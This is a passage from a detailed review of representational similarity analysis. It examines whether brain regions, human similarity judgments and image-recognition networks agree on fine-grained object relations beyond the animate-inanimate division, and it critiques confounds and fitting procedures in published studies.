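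Another analysis matched the judgments and the IT data on agreement between individuals instead of on the variance the model explained. The model still explained more of the variance in one judge's RDM (0.31 on average) than in one scanned person's (0.21). The judgments therefore appear to be more categorical than IT, not just less noisy.

Finally, Mur and colleagues subtracted the model's predictions and correlated the residuals. The residuals of human and monkey IT correlated significantly with each other, but those of the judgments didn't correlate significantly with either. This result is compatible with the positive correlations within categories, although the paper doesn't discuss the apparent conflict.

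Many of the within-category correlations partly reflect divisions that the model already includes. The 0.60 among images of humans includes the contrast between faces and bodies, and the 0.40 among faces includes the contrast between humans and animals. Only six sets contain none of the model's divisions: human faces, animal faces, human bodies, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. The model predicts the same distance for every pair within one of these sets, so subtracting its predictions leaves the correlation unchanged. IT and judgments correlated significantly in three of the six (human bodies, natural objects and artificial objects), so some finer agreement remains in the residuals.

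That agreement covers a small part of the matrix. If the inanimate images were evenly split between natural and artificial objects, the six sets would contain 816 of the 4,560 pairs, or 18%. The residual correlation also includes the 2,304 pairs that cross between animate and inanimate, where IT and judgments correlated at −0.16. If the residuals varied equally in both halves of the matrix, this would cancel out a correlation of about +0.16 among the remaining pairs. Human and monkey IT correlated at +0.19 among the crossing pairs, so those pairs did not offset their agreement within the categories.

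Adding noise to equate the RDMs may also have hidden a weak correlation with the judgments, because the judgments would have needed the most noise. The combined evidence suggests that IT and human judgments agree on finer relations within particular categories, but not on a fine-grained order across all the images.

### Differences among animals

Researchers can avoid the broad division by using only animals. Connolly, Guntupalli and colleagues (2012), in *The representation of biological classes in the human brain*, scanned 12 people as they viewed six species: two primates, two birds and two insects. Activity patterns throughout the ventral visual cortex, the object-processing pathway that includes IT, reflected the three biological classes, which is direct evidence of structure below the animate level. But six species make only 15 pairs, and only three of those are within a class, so the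 study gives little information about relations inside each class.

Connolly and colleagues also found that the differences between the classes partly involved brain systems that normally respond to inanimate objects. A strict split between animate and inanimate would not predict this. The finding fits better with a suggestion, discussed in *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space* (2025), that the visual cortex arranges objects along a continuum or hierarchy of animacy. If insects are nearer to tools than monkeys are, the distances between animate and inanimate objects differ in meaningful ways, but a tree with a single top split would treat them as equal.

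An object's distance from the animate-inanimate boundary can also predict how quickly people categorize it. Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015), in *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, tested this with 24 objects. They recorded the brain's magnetic fields with magnetoencephalography (MEG) and, at each time point, fitted the boundary that best separated the responses to animate and inanimate objects. Objects far from the boundary should be less ambiguous, so people should categorize them faster.

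The predicted relationship appeared as early as 60 milliseconds after the image, and at many later time points. It also appeared in brain data from a task in which people ignored the object and classified a letter printed over it.

When Ritchie and colleagues analysed the two categories separately, the relationship was stronger for animate objects. An earlier MRI study by Carlson and colleagues had found it only for animate objects. In the MEG data, the inanimate correlations were also significant when averaged over time, but only the animate correlations rose and fell with the separation between the categories. Differences among animate objects thus seem to matter more for this task than differences among inanimate ones. However, distance from a boundary is only one number per object, so two animals at the same distance could still be very different.

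### Finer structure in the anterior temporal lobe

Patients with damage to the anterior temporal lobe often lose knowledge of what things are, which is one reason some theories treat the region as a hub that represents the meanings of all concepts. However, *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space* (Cox, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which 18 of 24 RSA studies found no semantic structure there. One of the exceptions used electrodes on the surface of the brain, but its RDM matched a detailed semantic reference no better than it matched a reference that only separated animate from inanimate things.

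Cox and colleagues reanalysed these electrode recordings, which came from ten patients preparing for brain surgery. The patients had named 100 line drawings, half of animate things and half of inanimate ones. The detailed reference came from lists of features people had given for each item. With RSA, the correlation was again positive over all the items, but within animates and within inanimates it was indistinguishable from zero at every time point they tested.

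Cox and colleagues showed in a simulation that a region can produce this result even if it represents finer relations. The largest component of the reference, which mainly separated animate from inanimate items, accounted for 81% of its variance. The next two accounted for about 4% each and mainly separated items within the two categories. The researchers simulated 24 signals, 12 of which were uninformative. When the other 12 encoded only the animate-inanimate division, RSA with the detailed reference gave correlations at least as high as when they encoded all three components. Averaging 12 signals that repeat one contrast removes much of the noise, whereas encoding three components leaves only four signals for each.

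The researchers looked for the finer structure using representational similarity learning. They gave each item a position on each of the three components, then fitted a regression that predicted these positions from the electrode recordings. They tested the predictions on items left out of the fitting. Unlike RSA, the regression can leave out uninformative electrodes and give more weight to useful ones.

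With this method, the researchers found structure within both categories. They could predict items' positions on all three components from recordings made between about 200 and 400 milliseconds after a drawing appeared, including differences among animate items on the second component and among inanimate items on the third. When they converted the predicted positions back into similarities, the correlations with the reference were 6 to 13 times as large as in RSA.

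The result depended partly on how they constrained the regression. Their preferred method assumes that only a few electrodes are informative, that these electrodes often have correlated activity, and that each carries information about all three components. When they analysed the full second after each drawing appeared, this method recovered the first two components. A more common method, whose only assumption is that few electrodes are informative, recovered just the first, although that component also included differences within animates and within inanimates.

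As with fitted embeddings, success here shows that the information can be extracted, but the raw distances may not reflect it. So the null result from RSA can be correct for the same electrodes if the finer relations contribute too little to those distances for RSA to detect.

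## What does a shared animate-inanimate division show?

Two systems can separate animals from objects for different reasons. Most animals have a face, limbs and a rounded body, and most inanimate objects don't. A system that responds only to these visual features will therefore divide ordinary pictures in nearly the same way as one that represents whether something is alive. If only the broad division matches, a high correlation shows that both systems respond strongly to some difference between the two sets of pictures, but that difference may not be animacy and may not be the same in each system.

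A few unusual pictures hardly affect the score. Suppose one system divides 96 pictures evenly by category, another divides them evenly by appearance, and they disagree about only four: a doll and a statue, which look alive, and a sponge and a coral, which don't. Idealized zero-one RDMs of the two divisions still correlate at 0.84. If the systems disagreed about 24 pictures, 12 in each half, the correlation would drop to 0.24. To find out whether a system responds to category or appearance, researchers need many pictures in which the two conflict.

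### Shape clusters in monkey IT

Kiani and colleagues found that the top split in monkey IT responses separated animate from inanimate pictures. Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013), in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership*, found no such split when they recorded 94 IT neurons in two monkeys viewing 213 pictures. Animate objects made up about 40% of both top branches of their tree. The branches differed instead in object area, with bulky objects forming more than 60% of one and about 20% of the other. Faces clustered together, but inside a larger group of round objects that included a cup, a ball and a sea urchin.

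To compare explanations, Baldassi and colleagues sorted the pictures in three ways: into 11 semantic categories, into 15 shape categories from a computer model of object recognition, and into eight categories based on simple properties such as brightness and area. They then divided the neural responses into 15 clusters, repeating this 1,000 times because the clustering program gives slightly different results on each run. On average, about four clusters matched a semantic category, five matched a shape category and three matched a category based on a simple property.

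More than half of the semantic matches also matched a visual category, and these overlapped more with the visual category than with the semantic one. Fish, for example, belonged to a wider group of horizontally elongated objects. The main exceptions were four-limbed animals and, less consistently, birds. But in one analysis even the four-limbed animals clustered with grand pianos and cars, so all three may share a visual feature that the computer model did not capture.

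Baldassi and colleagues sampled fewer neurons than Kiani and colleagues, from a smaller part of IT, and used different pictures. Their result therefore doesn't rule out an animate-inanimate division across IT as a whole. But it shows that a cluster of faces or fish is weak evidence for a semantic category unless the researcher checks what else is in the cluster.

### Snakes and ropes

Another approach is to pair animals with objects of roughly the same shape. In *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen (2016) chose 16 kinds of object in four groups, each with two animals and two inanimate objects of similar shape. The pairs included snake and rope, snail and bun, and ladybird and computer mouse.

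Proklova and colleagues checked the matching with a search task in which volunteers looked for one picture among 15 copies of another. A longer search meant that the two pictures looked more alike. Within the four groups, two objects of the same category were no more alike on this measure than an animal and an inanimate object.

The researchers then analysed brain scans of 17 other people. For each small region of the brain, they fitted a regression to the distances between response patterns:

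neural distance = β₁ · (visual distance) + β₂ · (category distance) + error

The visual distance came from the search times. The category distance was 1 for pairs of an animal and an object and 0 for all other pairs. A positive β₂ means that responses to an animal and an object differ more than their visual distance predicts.

Visual distance predicted neural distance in a large area extending from primary to high-level visual cortex. Category made a separate contribution in a few clusters totaling about 15% of that volume. Most of these clusters remained when Proklova and colleagues replaced the overall visual distance with separate measures of outline and texture. Category information therefore remained detectable after a careful control for shape, though only in part of the visual system.

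Average activity also differed between animals and objects of the same shape. In regions that preferred either animals or objects, the preference was significant for six of the eight pairs. It was absent for snail and bun, perhaps because people often see snail shells with no animal inside.

But a snake still has features that a rope lacks. Proklova and colleagues acknowledge that some of these, such as eyes, may be too inconspicuous to affect search times. Once the brain recognizes the animal, it could even represent features that aren't visible in the picture. So β₂ could reflect animal features rather than animacy itself.

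### Cow-shaped mugs

Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, addressed this problem by using inanimate objects that look like animals. They used nine sets of three pictures: an animal, an ordinary object, and a lookalike, which was the same kind of object shaped like the animal. One set had a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug.

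The researchers compared an animacy model, which groups lookalikes with objects, and an appearance model, which groups them with animals. The two models are identical for the 18 animals and ordinary objects. Adding the nine lookalikes reduces their correlation from 1 to 0.07. Each model separates 162 of the 351 pairs in the full set, but only 81 of those pairs are separated in both models.

Bracci and colleagues tested the models on human similarity judgments, the last layers of two image networks, and brain scans of 16 people. The scans covered ventral occipitotemporal cortex, part of high-level visual cortex that overlaps with human IT.

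| System | Correlation with animacy model | Correlation with appearance model |
|---|---|---|
| Human similarity judgments | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Posterior ventral cortex | not significant | significant |
| Anterior ventral cortex | significant | significant, and higher than for animacy |

All five separated animals from ordinary objects, so a study without lookalikes, such as a cow-shaped mug, would have found the same broad division in each. The cortex grouped the lookalikes with animals, while people's judgments and the networks grouped them mainly with objects. The cortical result was the same when people in the scanner reported whether a picture showed a living animal and when they reported whether it looked like one.

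Responses in the anterior region still differed between animals and lookalikes, so some information about category remained there. This difference was smaller than the difference between either group and the ordinary objects. Responses there also linked a duck-shaped kettle to a duck, but not reliably to a kettle.

The networks' match with the animacy model may have a visual explanation too. Compared pixel by pixel, the lookalikes resembled their ordinary counterparts but not the animals they were made to look like. The networks had learned to label 1,000 kinds of things, about 40% of them animals, without explicit training on animacy. They could have grouped a cow-shaped mug with an ordinary mug because of its material or handle, or because both belong to the class of mugs, without any information about what is alive. The networks' division matched people's but may have had a different basis.

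### Resemblance to humans and the animacy continuum

The proposed animacy continuum ranks primates above insects, but the same order could come from how closely animals resemble people. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* (2021) separated these explanations using a face picture and a body picture of each of 24 animals. The animals came from six levels of an intuitive hierarchy: two groups of mammals, then birds, reptiles and amphibians, fish, and invertebrates such as insects. The set also included six pictures of plants and mushrooms.

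The study concluded that resemblance to human faces and bodies can be mistaken for an animacy continuum. *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space* summarizes the study as finding that this resemblance explained most of the variance in the similarity of brain responses, and that the hierarchy usually explained no additional variance. A cortex that responds to human-like faces would respond to a person more as it does to a monkey than as it does to a beetle, even if it did not represent where either animal belongs in a taxonomy.

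*Representational dynamics* also measured when these effects occur by recording electrical activity from the scalps of 25 people viewing the same pictures. A classifier was best at distinguishing faces from bodies, and at distinguishing animals high in the hierarchy from those low in it, about 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The signal for animals versus non-animals was weaker then, but was the only one of the three still significant after 400 milliseconds.

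The similar timing is consistent with a common source for the first two effects but doesn't prove one. The later signal suggests that the brain also makes a binary distinction that doesn't depend on resemblance to humans, but the study used too few inanimate pictures (six) to show much about what that distinction involves. According to the study, the 92-image set used in many earlier studies contains many mammals, whose human-like faces and bodies may have contributed to the animate-inanimate division found with that set.

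### Evidence that more than appearance matters

Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, found evidence that the animacy continuum has a less visual component. They compared two explanations of the continuum: how strongly an animal displays features typical of animals, and how much people see it as an agent. To measure agency, they had people rate 40 animals for thoughtfulness and for feelings, then averaged the two ratings. They measured the visual features partly with an image network, and chose animals for which the agency and visual measures diverged.

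Each measure explained a separate part of the continuum in the brain responses, and together they explained all of it. This conflicts with an account based only on typical animal features. The conflict with the 2021 study is less clear, because the animals that people consider thoughtful may also look the most human. To separate agency from human resemblance, researchers would need animals that are high in one and low in the other.

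Proklova and colleagues cite studies in which spoken names of animals and large objects activated different parts of high-level visual cortex in people blind from birth, much as they do in sighted people. At least some of the organization therefore doesn't depend on visual experience. But the same cortex can extract shape from touch and sound, so these studies don't rule out an organization based on shape.

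### How a single pixel can imitate a hierarchy

These experiments separate features that researchers already suspected. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, used simulations to show what an unsuspected feature could do. In the first, two numbers describe each bird, dog, aeroplane or bicycle. One system bases similarity on the straight-line distance between items x and y, and the other on the angle between them:

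κ₁(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

κ₂(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

Here σ determines how quickly similarity declines with distance. For birds and bicycles, items that were close together also had a small angle between them, and the two systems' similarity matrices correlated highly. The correlation was low for dogs and aeroplanes, where distance and angle were not related. Two clusters can be far apart, for instance, and still have an angle of zero between them if they lie on the same line from the origin.

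Dujmović and colleagues call the high correlation between unlike systems a mimic effect. They call its dependence on the stimuli a modulation effect.

In the next simulation, the researchers trained image networks on CIFAR-10 photographs after changing one pixel in each, at a location that depended on the image's class. These networks classified the altered images perfectly but were near chance without the pixel, so they had learned to rely on it. In one version, the distances between the ten pixel locations followed the distances between classes in an ordinary network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the pixel network and the ordinary one was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks.

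Predicting the class was not enough to produce this score. When the distances between pixel locations were unrelated or opposite to those between classes, networks still classified the images perfectly, but the RSA scores were much lower. On images without the pixel, the scores were low for every arrangement.

The researchers repeated the test with recordings from macaque IT, replacing the pixel with a small patch. A network that relied on the patch matched IT as well as an ordinary network did, as long as the patch locations followed the distances in the IT data.

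In their final simulation, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels using only the category hierarchy of images from earlier comparisons of humans, monkeys and networks, because no natural image set would be designed around a brain's RDM. In one arrangement, the pixels for inanimate categories were near the top of the image and those for animate categories were near the bottom. Among the animate categories, the pixels for humans were on the left and those for animals on the right, with separate places for faces and bodies.

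The network trained on these pixels correlated with human IT as strongly as a network trained on natural images. When each category was assigned a random location, the correlation was significantly lower. A feature unrelated to how people recognize objects can therefore produce a high score if it is in the test images and its values differ more between categories that are further apart in the tree.

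Many natural features could meet this condition. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, color and texture, so a system using one of these features could match a system using another. But the simulations show only that this can happen, and Dujmović and colleagues say they can't tell whether such confounds produced the scores in published studies. The flaw in their pixel networks was also easy to detect, because the networks failed on ordinary photographs.

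A within-category correlation could provide another check. Every image in a category had its pixel in the same place, so the pixel contained no information about which human faces were more alike. If an ordinary network's similarities correlated with IT's within categories, that network should score higher than the pixel network there, even though their overall scores were equal. The paper reports only scores over all the categories.

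### Shared geometry or shared mechanism?

One reply to this criticism is that RSA compares geometry, the arrangement of distances between items, and not the mechanism that produces it. Dujmović and colleagues discuss papers by Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen and by Kriegeskorte and Wei, which point out that two groups of neurons can have the same geometry with different patterns of activity. Ignoring that difference can be an advantage, because if later brain areas depend only on the geometry, it doesn't matter which neurons carry the information.

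Dujmović and colleagues accept this point but argue that ignoring which neurons respond is different from ignoring what they respond to. Suppose one system represents the shininess of objects and another represents their shape. Their representations could have the same geometry for a set in which shiny objects, such as balloons and light bulbs, also have similar shapes. A researcher couldn't tell from that match whether vision relies on shininess or shape.

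A stronger reply comes from holism, the view that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, two systems with the same geometry have similar representations by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the geometries may match for one set of images but not for another. Even a holist would therefore have to say which images the claim of similarity covers.

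Part of the dispute is about wording. The paper acknowledges that many researchers use "similar representations" as shorthand for similar geometry, but it also quotes studies that draw stronger conclusions. For example, Cichy and colleagues found that a network's RDMs corresponded to those of the human brain, and concluded that the brain's hierarchy of visual representations results from the demands of categorizing objects. Matching RDMs are compatible with this explanation but don't rule out others.

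The critics still consider RSA useful when each RDM expresses a specific hypothesis, such as that brightness determines the distances. Regression can remove the influence of a suspected confound, but complex photographs may contain others that nobody has thought to measure. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* therefore calls for experiments that manipulate images to remove confounds.

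The lookalike study by Bracci and colleagues did this and also compared five predictors of the brain's distances in the anterior region: appearance, animacy, human judgments and the two networks. Appearance predicted the distances best. This is good evidence against animacy as the main basis of the division in that region, although it doesn't show which aspects of an animal's appearance matter.

Similar confounds can occur within a broad category. Among the 24 animals in the 2021 study, resemblance to humans could still be mistaken for taxonomy. A network that matches the brain's distances between animals may share the brain's sensitivity to human-like faces without sharing a taxonomy. Within-category comparisons therefore also need stimuli that separate these explanations.

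## Do image networks match brains and people within categories?

Image networks share some within-category relations with brains and people, but the evidence is weaker than their overall correlations suggest. Most studies score all pairs of images together. Many also fit the networks to the brain or behavioural data first, which can raise a score just by enlarging a broad division. The few studies that test one level at a time have found agreement at some levels but not others, and agreement isn't always weaker at the fine level.

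### Early models lacked the broad divisions of IT

In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 computer representations with human and monkey IT, using the brain data from the earlier comparison of the two species. Twenty-seven representations came from models with hand-designed features or little training, and one combined all 27. The rest came from AlexNet, an eight-layer image network from 2012 trained on 1.2 million photographs to recognize 1,000 classes of object. AlexNet is far less accurate than later networks, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but few studies have examined a network's categories in as much detail as this one.

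The researchers fitted a category model to each RDM and used the share of variance it explained as an index of how categorical the representation was. Human IT had an index of 0.4. After they added noise to the computer models to match the noise in the scans, all 28 older representations had an index below 0.16, and most were below 0.1. AlexNet's layers were also less categorical than IT.

Most of the older models barely had a broad division, so sharing one with IT can't explain much of their similarity to it. Their correlations with IT were small but usually significant, which suggests that they shared some visual relations with it. Several grouped the human faces, but most of those photographs showed the face from the front and so looked alike. Unlike IT, the models without supervised training didn't place human and animal faces in a single cluster.

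AlexNet's seventh layer separated human from animal faces, and natural from artificial objects, more strongly than IT did. IT separated animate from inanimate objects, and faces from bodies, more strongly than AlexNet did. Mur and colleagues had found that human judgments differed from IT in roughly the same direction on these divisions.

### Fitting AlexNet to human IT

A network may contain the features that matter in IT but weight them wrongly. Comparing its raw distances with the brain's would then underestimate the match, perhaps more for some networks than for others. To test this, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte adjusted AlexNet in two steps.

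They first trained three linear classifiers on layer 7 features to separate animate from inanimate images, faces from other images, and bodies from other images. The 884 training images were not in the brain study. Each classifier gives an image a single number, which shows how far the image lies from the boundary between the two categories and on which side.

They then combined AlexNet's eight layers and the three classifier outputs, with one weight for each. If representation k has weight wₖ and puts images i and j at distance dₖ(i, j), the distance d(i, j) in the combination satisfies:

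d²(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ² · dₖ²(i, j)

The squared distances are additive, so a regression on the RDMs can find the 11 weights. The researchers fitted the weights to human IT with 88 images and predicted the distances among the other eight, repeating this until every pair had a prediction. The scores below are Kendall's τ-a correlations.

| Representation | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of the 27 older models | 0.17 | 0.25 |
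| AlexNet, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| AlexNet, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| AlexNet, layer 8 (class scores) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Animate-inanimate classifier | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Face classifier | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Body classifier | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Fitted combination of layers and classifiers | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The researchers estimated that the noise ceiling for human IT was between 0.26 and 0.48. The fitted combination falls within this range, and they concluded that it fully explained their IT data apart from noise.

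However, the ceiling covers all pairs of images, and a representation can reach it with very little detail. The animate-inanimate classifier describes each image with one number, yet it matched human IT about as well as all of layer 7 did. The three classifier outputs together reached the ceiling without any of AlexNet's layers. These outputs also vary within categories, so they may contain some finer structure, but the researchers had trained the classifiers only to separate categories. So reaching the overall ceiling doesn't show that a model has the right relations among faces or among tools.

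The fit can also raise the score without improving any of those relations. Suppose the broad division accounts for a share w₁ of the variance in the IT distances and w₂ in the network's, and the remaining variation correlates at r_in. The overall correlation is then:

r = √(w₁w₂) + √((1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)) · r_in

With w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.2 and r_in = 0.3, r is 0.51. If fitting enlarges the broad division until it accounts for half the variance in the network, as it does in IT, r rises to 0.65 although r_in is still 0.3. Enlarging the division further raises r to a maximum of 0.74, when the division accounts for 92% of the variance in the network but only 50% in IT. The regression gives more weight to the broad division because the network predicts that part of IT best.

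In the actual study, the fitted combination was about as categorical as IT. The same procedure failed with the older models, whose fitted combination scored only 0.13 with human IT, less than the unfitted combination. The older models' features separated the categories poorly, so there was no strong division for the fit to enlarge. A linear classifier could tell animate from inanimate images with 76% accuracy using those models' combined features, compared with 96% using the features AlexNet learned in training.

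### What within-category similarity predicted

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte also examined whether representations that resemble IT are better for recognizing categories. Across the 28 older representations and seven layers of AlexNet, accuracy at separating animate from inanimate images had a correlation of 0.75 with similarity to human IT and 0.68 with similarity to monkey IT.

A representation that separates animate from inanimate images as IT does should be good at this task, so these results might reflect only that broad division. To check, the researchers recomputed each representation's similarity to IT using only pairs of animate images and pairs of inanimate images. This within-category similarity still predicted accuracy, with a correlation of 0.45 for human IT and 0.67 for monkey IT.

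A correlation of 0.67 across models means that more accurate models tended to have higher within-category scores. Neither figure is itself a within-category RSA score, so all of those scores could still be low. Seven of the 35 representations are layers of one network, so they aren't independent.

Removing the crossing pairs hardly changed the result for monkey IT (0.68 and 0.67) but lowered the result for human IT from 0.75 to 0.45. Noise may explain part of this difference. The researchers suggest that the monkey recordings were less noisy than the human scans, and noise affects the score more once the broad division no longer contributes to it.

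The pairs within animates include both faces and bodies, so a model could score high on them by separating faces from bodies, without matching IT on which faces or which bodies are similar. In the study, models with better features for the broad division also tended to match IT more closely at finer levels, at least down to the division between faces and bodies.

### Nine networks and one set of brain data

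*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine networks with brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. The networks had 8 to 201 layers. On a standard object recognition test, AlexNet's top five guesses omitted the correct label for 20.9% of photographs, compared with 4.9% for the most accurate of the nine.

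Their fitting procedure was more flexible than the one from 2014. They reduced each layer to the 100 directions along which it varied most across 3,020 other photographs, weighted each direction separately, and then weighted each layer. Each test used 12 images and five people left out of the fitting.

The researchers computed the noise ceiling from the same held-out images and people that they used for the networks' scores. For this method they cite Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2020), *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity*, an addendum to the 2014 study. A ceiling from a different set of images might not be the right limit for a fitted model's predictions.

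With random weights, the networks explained an average of 12% of the variance in human IT that any model could explain. Training them to recognize objects raised this to about 20%, and fitting the untrained networks to IT raised it to 21%. Networks that were both trained and fitted explained 48%.

Fitting also made the networks hard to tell apart. Before the weights within layers were fitted, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than the variation between people, but no pair did afterwards. MobileNet, a small network, scored lowest of the nine before training and fitting, and highest after both. Neither depth nor accuracy at recognizing objects predicted which networks matched IT best.

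These results could mean that all nine networks learned similar features, as Storrs and colleagues suggest. But the equality holds for scores over all pairs of images, and Avitan and Golan's recovery tests showed that flexible fitting can hide differences between networks. The image set contained 20 human faces, which make 190 of the 1,891 pairs. A test set of 12 images has 66 pairs, and on average about seven of them would be pairs of human faces. Two networks could give completely different similarities for those seven pairs and still have similar scores.

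In MobileNet, the score improved greatly as the researchers increased the number of directions used in the fit from 1 to 10, and had levelled off by 50. Adding the network's smaller directions, where finer distinctions might lie, therefore did little to improve the match to the brain data. The large directions needn't correspond to categories, though, and a better set of scans might show that the small ones help.

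Storrs and colleagues point out that the classes used to train these networks include neither "person" nor "face", so we can't expect the networks to give faces the same weight as the brain does. Fitting can correct such imbalances. Without fitting, networks trained on object recognition left about 80% of the explainable variance unexplained.

### Human judgments and category labels

*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) compares how well networks and simple category labels predict the judgments of 92 images that Mur and colleagues had collected from 16 people. The networks were AlexNet and VGG-16, which has 16 layers and is more accurate.

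To build the competing models, 15 other people described each image with category names and visible features, such as colours and parts. Another 14 people judged which descriptions applied to which images. The category names were superordinate (such as "organism"), basic ("face") or subordinate ("great dane"). Each category name served as one division in a category model.

The researchers used 84 images to fit weights to the labels and to the features in each network layer, then predicted people's judgments for the other eight images. In both networks, the last layer predicted the judgments best, but the superordinate and basic labels each did better than any layer of either network.

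Category labels can therefore account for people's judgments better than a network with millions of learned weights. The judgments form four main clusters: humans, other animals, natural objects and artificial objects. If the inanimate images are split evenly between natural and artificial objects, about a quarter of the image pairs fall within a single cluster. The other pairs all cross a division that the labels describe directly.

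Jozwik and colleagues also added a network's features to the full set of category labels. If the network represented finer relations that people use and the labels miss, the combination should have predicted the judgments better than the labels alone. Adding features from the last layer of either network didn't improve the predictions, and adding features from the two layers before it made them worse, perhaps because the fit had too many weights to estimate.

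This is the closest the study comes to testing fine structure, but the test isn't sensitive. The category labels were already very close to the noise ceiling, which left little room for improvement. Some basic labels, such as "male", also describe differences within the main clusters, so they may have accounted for fine relations that the networks shared.

The subordinate labels failed to predict the judgments at all, but this is weak evidence that people ignore fine distinctions, because the method gives these labels almost no chance of improving predictions. Suppose only one image has the label "great dane". If that image is among the 84 used for fitting, no pair of test images differs on the label, so it is irrelevant to the test. If the image is among the eight test images, no pair in the fitting set differs on the label, so the regression cannot estimate its weight. The label cannot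 improve a prediction in either case. Jozwik and colleagues likewise suggest that the weights of such sparse predictors may not generalize to new images.

VGG-16 predicted the judgments no better than AlexNet, although it recognizes objects more accurately. But it did better than AlexNet in a 2016 study by Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, discussed by Jozwik and colleagues, in which people judged only pictures of animals. This may be because broad categories hide differences between networks that show up when all the pictures are of animals. However, the studies also used different tasks, and the animals appeared in natural settings while the 92 objects were on plain grey backgrounds.

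In Peterson and colleagues' study, fitted networks explained most of the variance in the judgments of animals. The animate-inanimate division can't account for this, because all the pictures were of animals. But the test held out judgments rather than pictures, so the fitted weights may have been partly specific to those pictures. The fitted version of VGG-16 was also worse than the original at classifying animals in new pictures.

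### When the coarse level is the weaker one

The odd-one-out data from Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues let us compare levels more directly, because each triplet belongs to a known level. The data also show that a network can match people less closely on broad relations than on fine ones.

The image classifier ViT-B closed about a tenth of the gap between chance and human agreement for coarse triplets, and two-fifths of it for fine ones. A classifier is trained to tell classes apart, but it doesn't have to group them into the broad categories that people use. Training usually penalizes confusing two breeds of dog as much as confusing a dog with a car.

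Such a network could correlate weakly with human judgments overall and still agree with them moderately well within categories, which is the reverse of the eight-noun example. This pattern fits the 2014 finding that computer models were less categorical than IT.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used human judgments to correct the mismatch. They trained a teacher network to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, then used the teacher's similarities to train other networks further. This brought the networks closer to people on the three-level dataset. Unlike weighting each layer, further training changes the network's own representations, so it can change both the order of distances within a category and the size of a broad division. Either change could produce an overall improvement, so the accuracy at each level still has to be checked against human agreement at that level.

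### Animals, scenes and the relations between them

In *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023) compared brains and networks across the division between animals and scenes, and within each of those categories. They used four photographs of each of six kinds of animal and six kinds of scene. Each animal had a matching scene, such as an ice landscape for the polar bear and a jungle for the gorilla. Nineteen people viewed the photographs in a brain scanner.

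Much of high-level visual cortex separated animals from scenes, as did the middle and upper layers of four networks trained to recognize objects (AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50). In the networks' last layers, however, animals moved closer to the scenes they live in, such as polar bears to ice and gorillas to jungle, and this relation became stronger than the division between animals and scenes.

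The distances in these layers also resembled people's judgments of which animals and scenes occur together, with scores from 0.46 for AlexNet to 0.65 for GoogLeNet. In the brain, this pairing of animals with scenes appeared only weakly, in frontal and parietal areas. This suggests that the networks and visual cortex shared a similar broad division but differed in the finer relations within it.

The animals in the test photographs had neutral backgrounds, so ice in the background can't explain why the polar bear was close to the ice landscapes. To find where the association came from, the researchers trained new copies of AlexNet on images in which they controlled how often each object appeared with the same kind of background. The score for the animal-scene pairing was 0.01 when objects and backgrounds were unrelated, 0.20 when they went together 58% of the time, and 0.32 when they always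 did.

The backgrounds also had an effect at a finer level. A model that groups photographs of the same kind of animal or scene scored 0.17 when the backgrounds were unrelated to the objects, and less than 0.06 when they were related. The same network design can therefore learn different relations among items depending on the training photographs.

To study the structure inside each half, Bracci and colleagues used two models. One placed the animals along an animacy continuum, from mammals through birds to a clownfish and a ladybird. The other separated open landscapes, which a person could move through, from close views of things such as leaves and branches. Of the models tested, the animacy continuum fit the animal-selective brain areas best, with scores from 0.70 to 0.84. The scene layout model fit best in two scene-selective areas, with scores of 0.38 and 0.47.

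A version of GoogLeNet trained on objects matched the animacy continuum in the same layers that separated animals from scenes. In its last layers, a simple grouping by kind of animal or scene fitted better. A version trained on scenes didn't match the layout model in any layer. The results were the same when the researchers analysed the animal pairs and the scene pairs separately, so the division between animals and scenes can't explain them.

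GoogLeNet's match with the animacy continuum could still be due to visual similarity. For each of the three steps, the researchers chose two animals with similar body shapes, such as the gorilla and the polar bear. A network that compared only body shapes would also place the animals at each step close together. As with the cow-shaped mugs, we would need images in which shape and animacy conflict to tell the two explanations apart.

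The missing layout structure can also be interpreted in more than one way. Bracci and colleagues note that their analysis detects the dominant dimensions of a representation and may miss weaker ones. The scene network might therefore contain layout information that a fitted regression could extract, as happened with the electrode recordings that Cox and colleagues reanalysed. But layout doesn't have much influence on the network's own distances, whereas it does in the scene areas of the brain. Bracci and colleagues doubt that training on recognition alone can reproduce the structure of those areas, because naming a scene and finding a way through it require different information.

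## Do word and language-model embeddings match fine-grained meaning?

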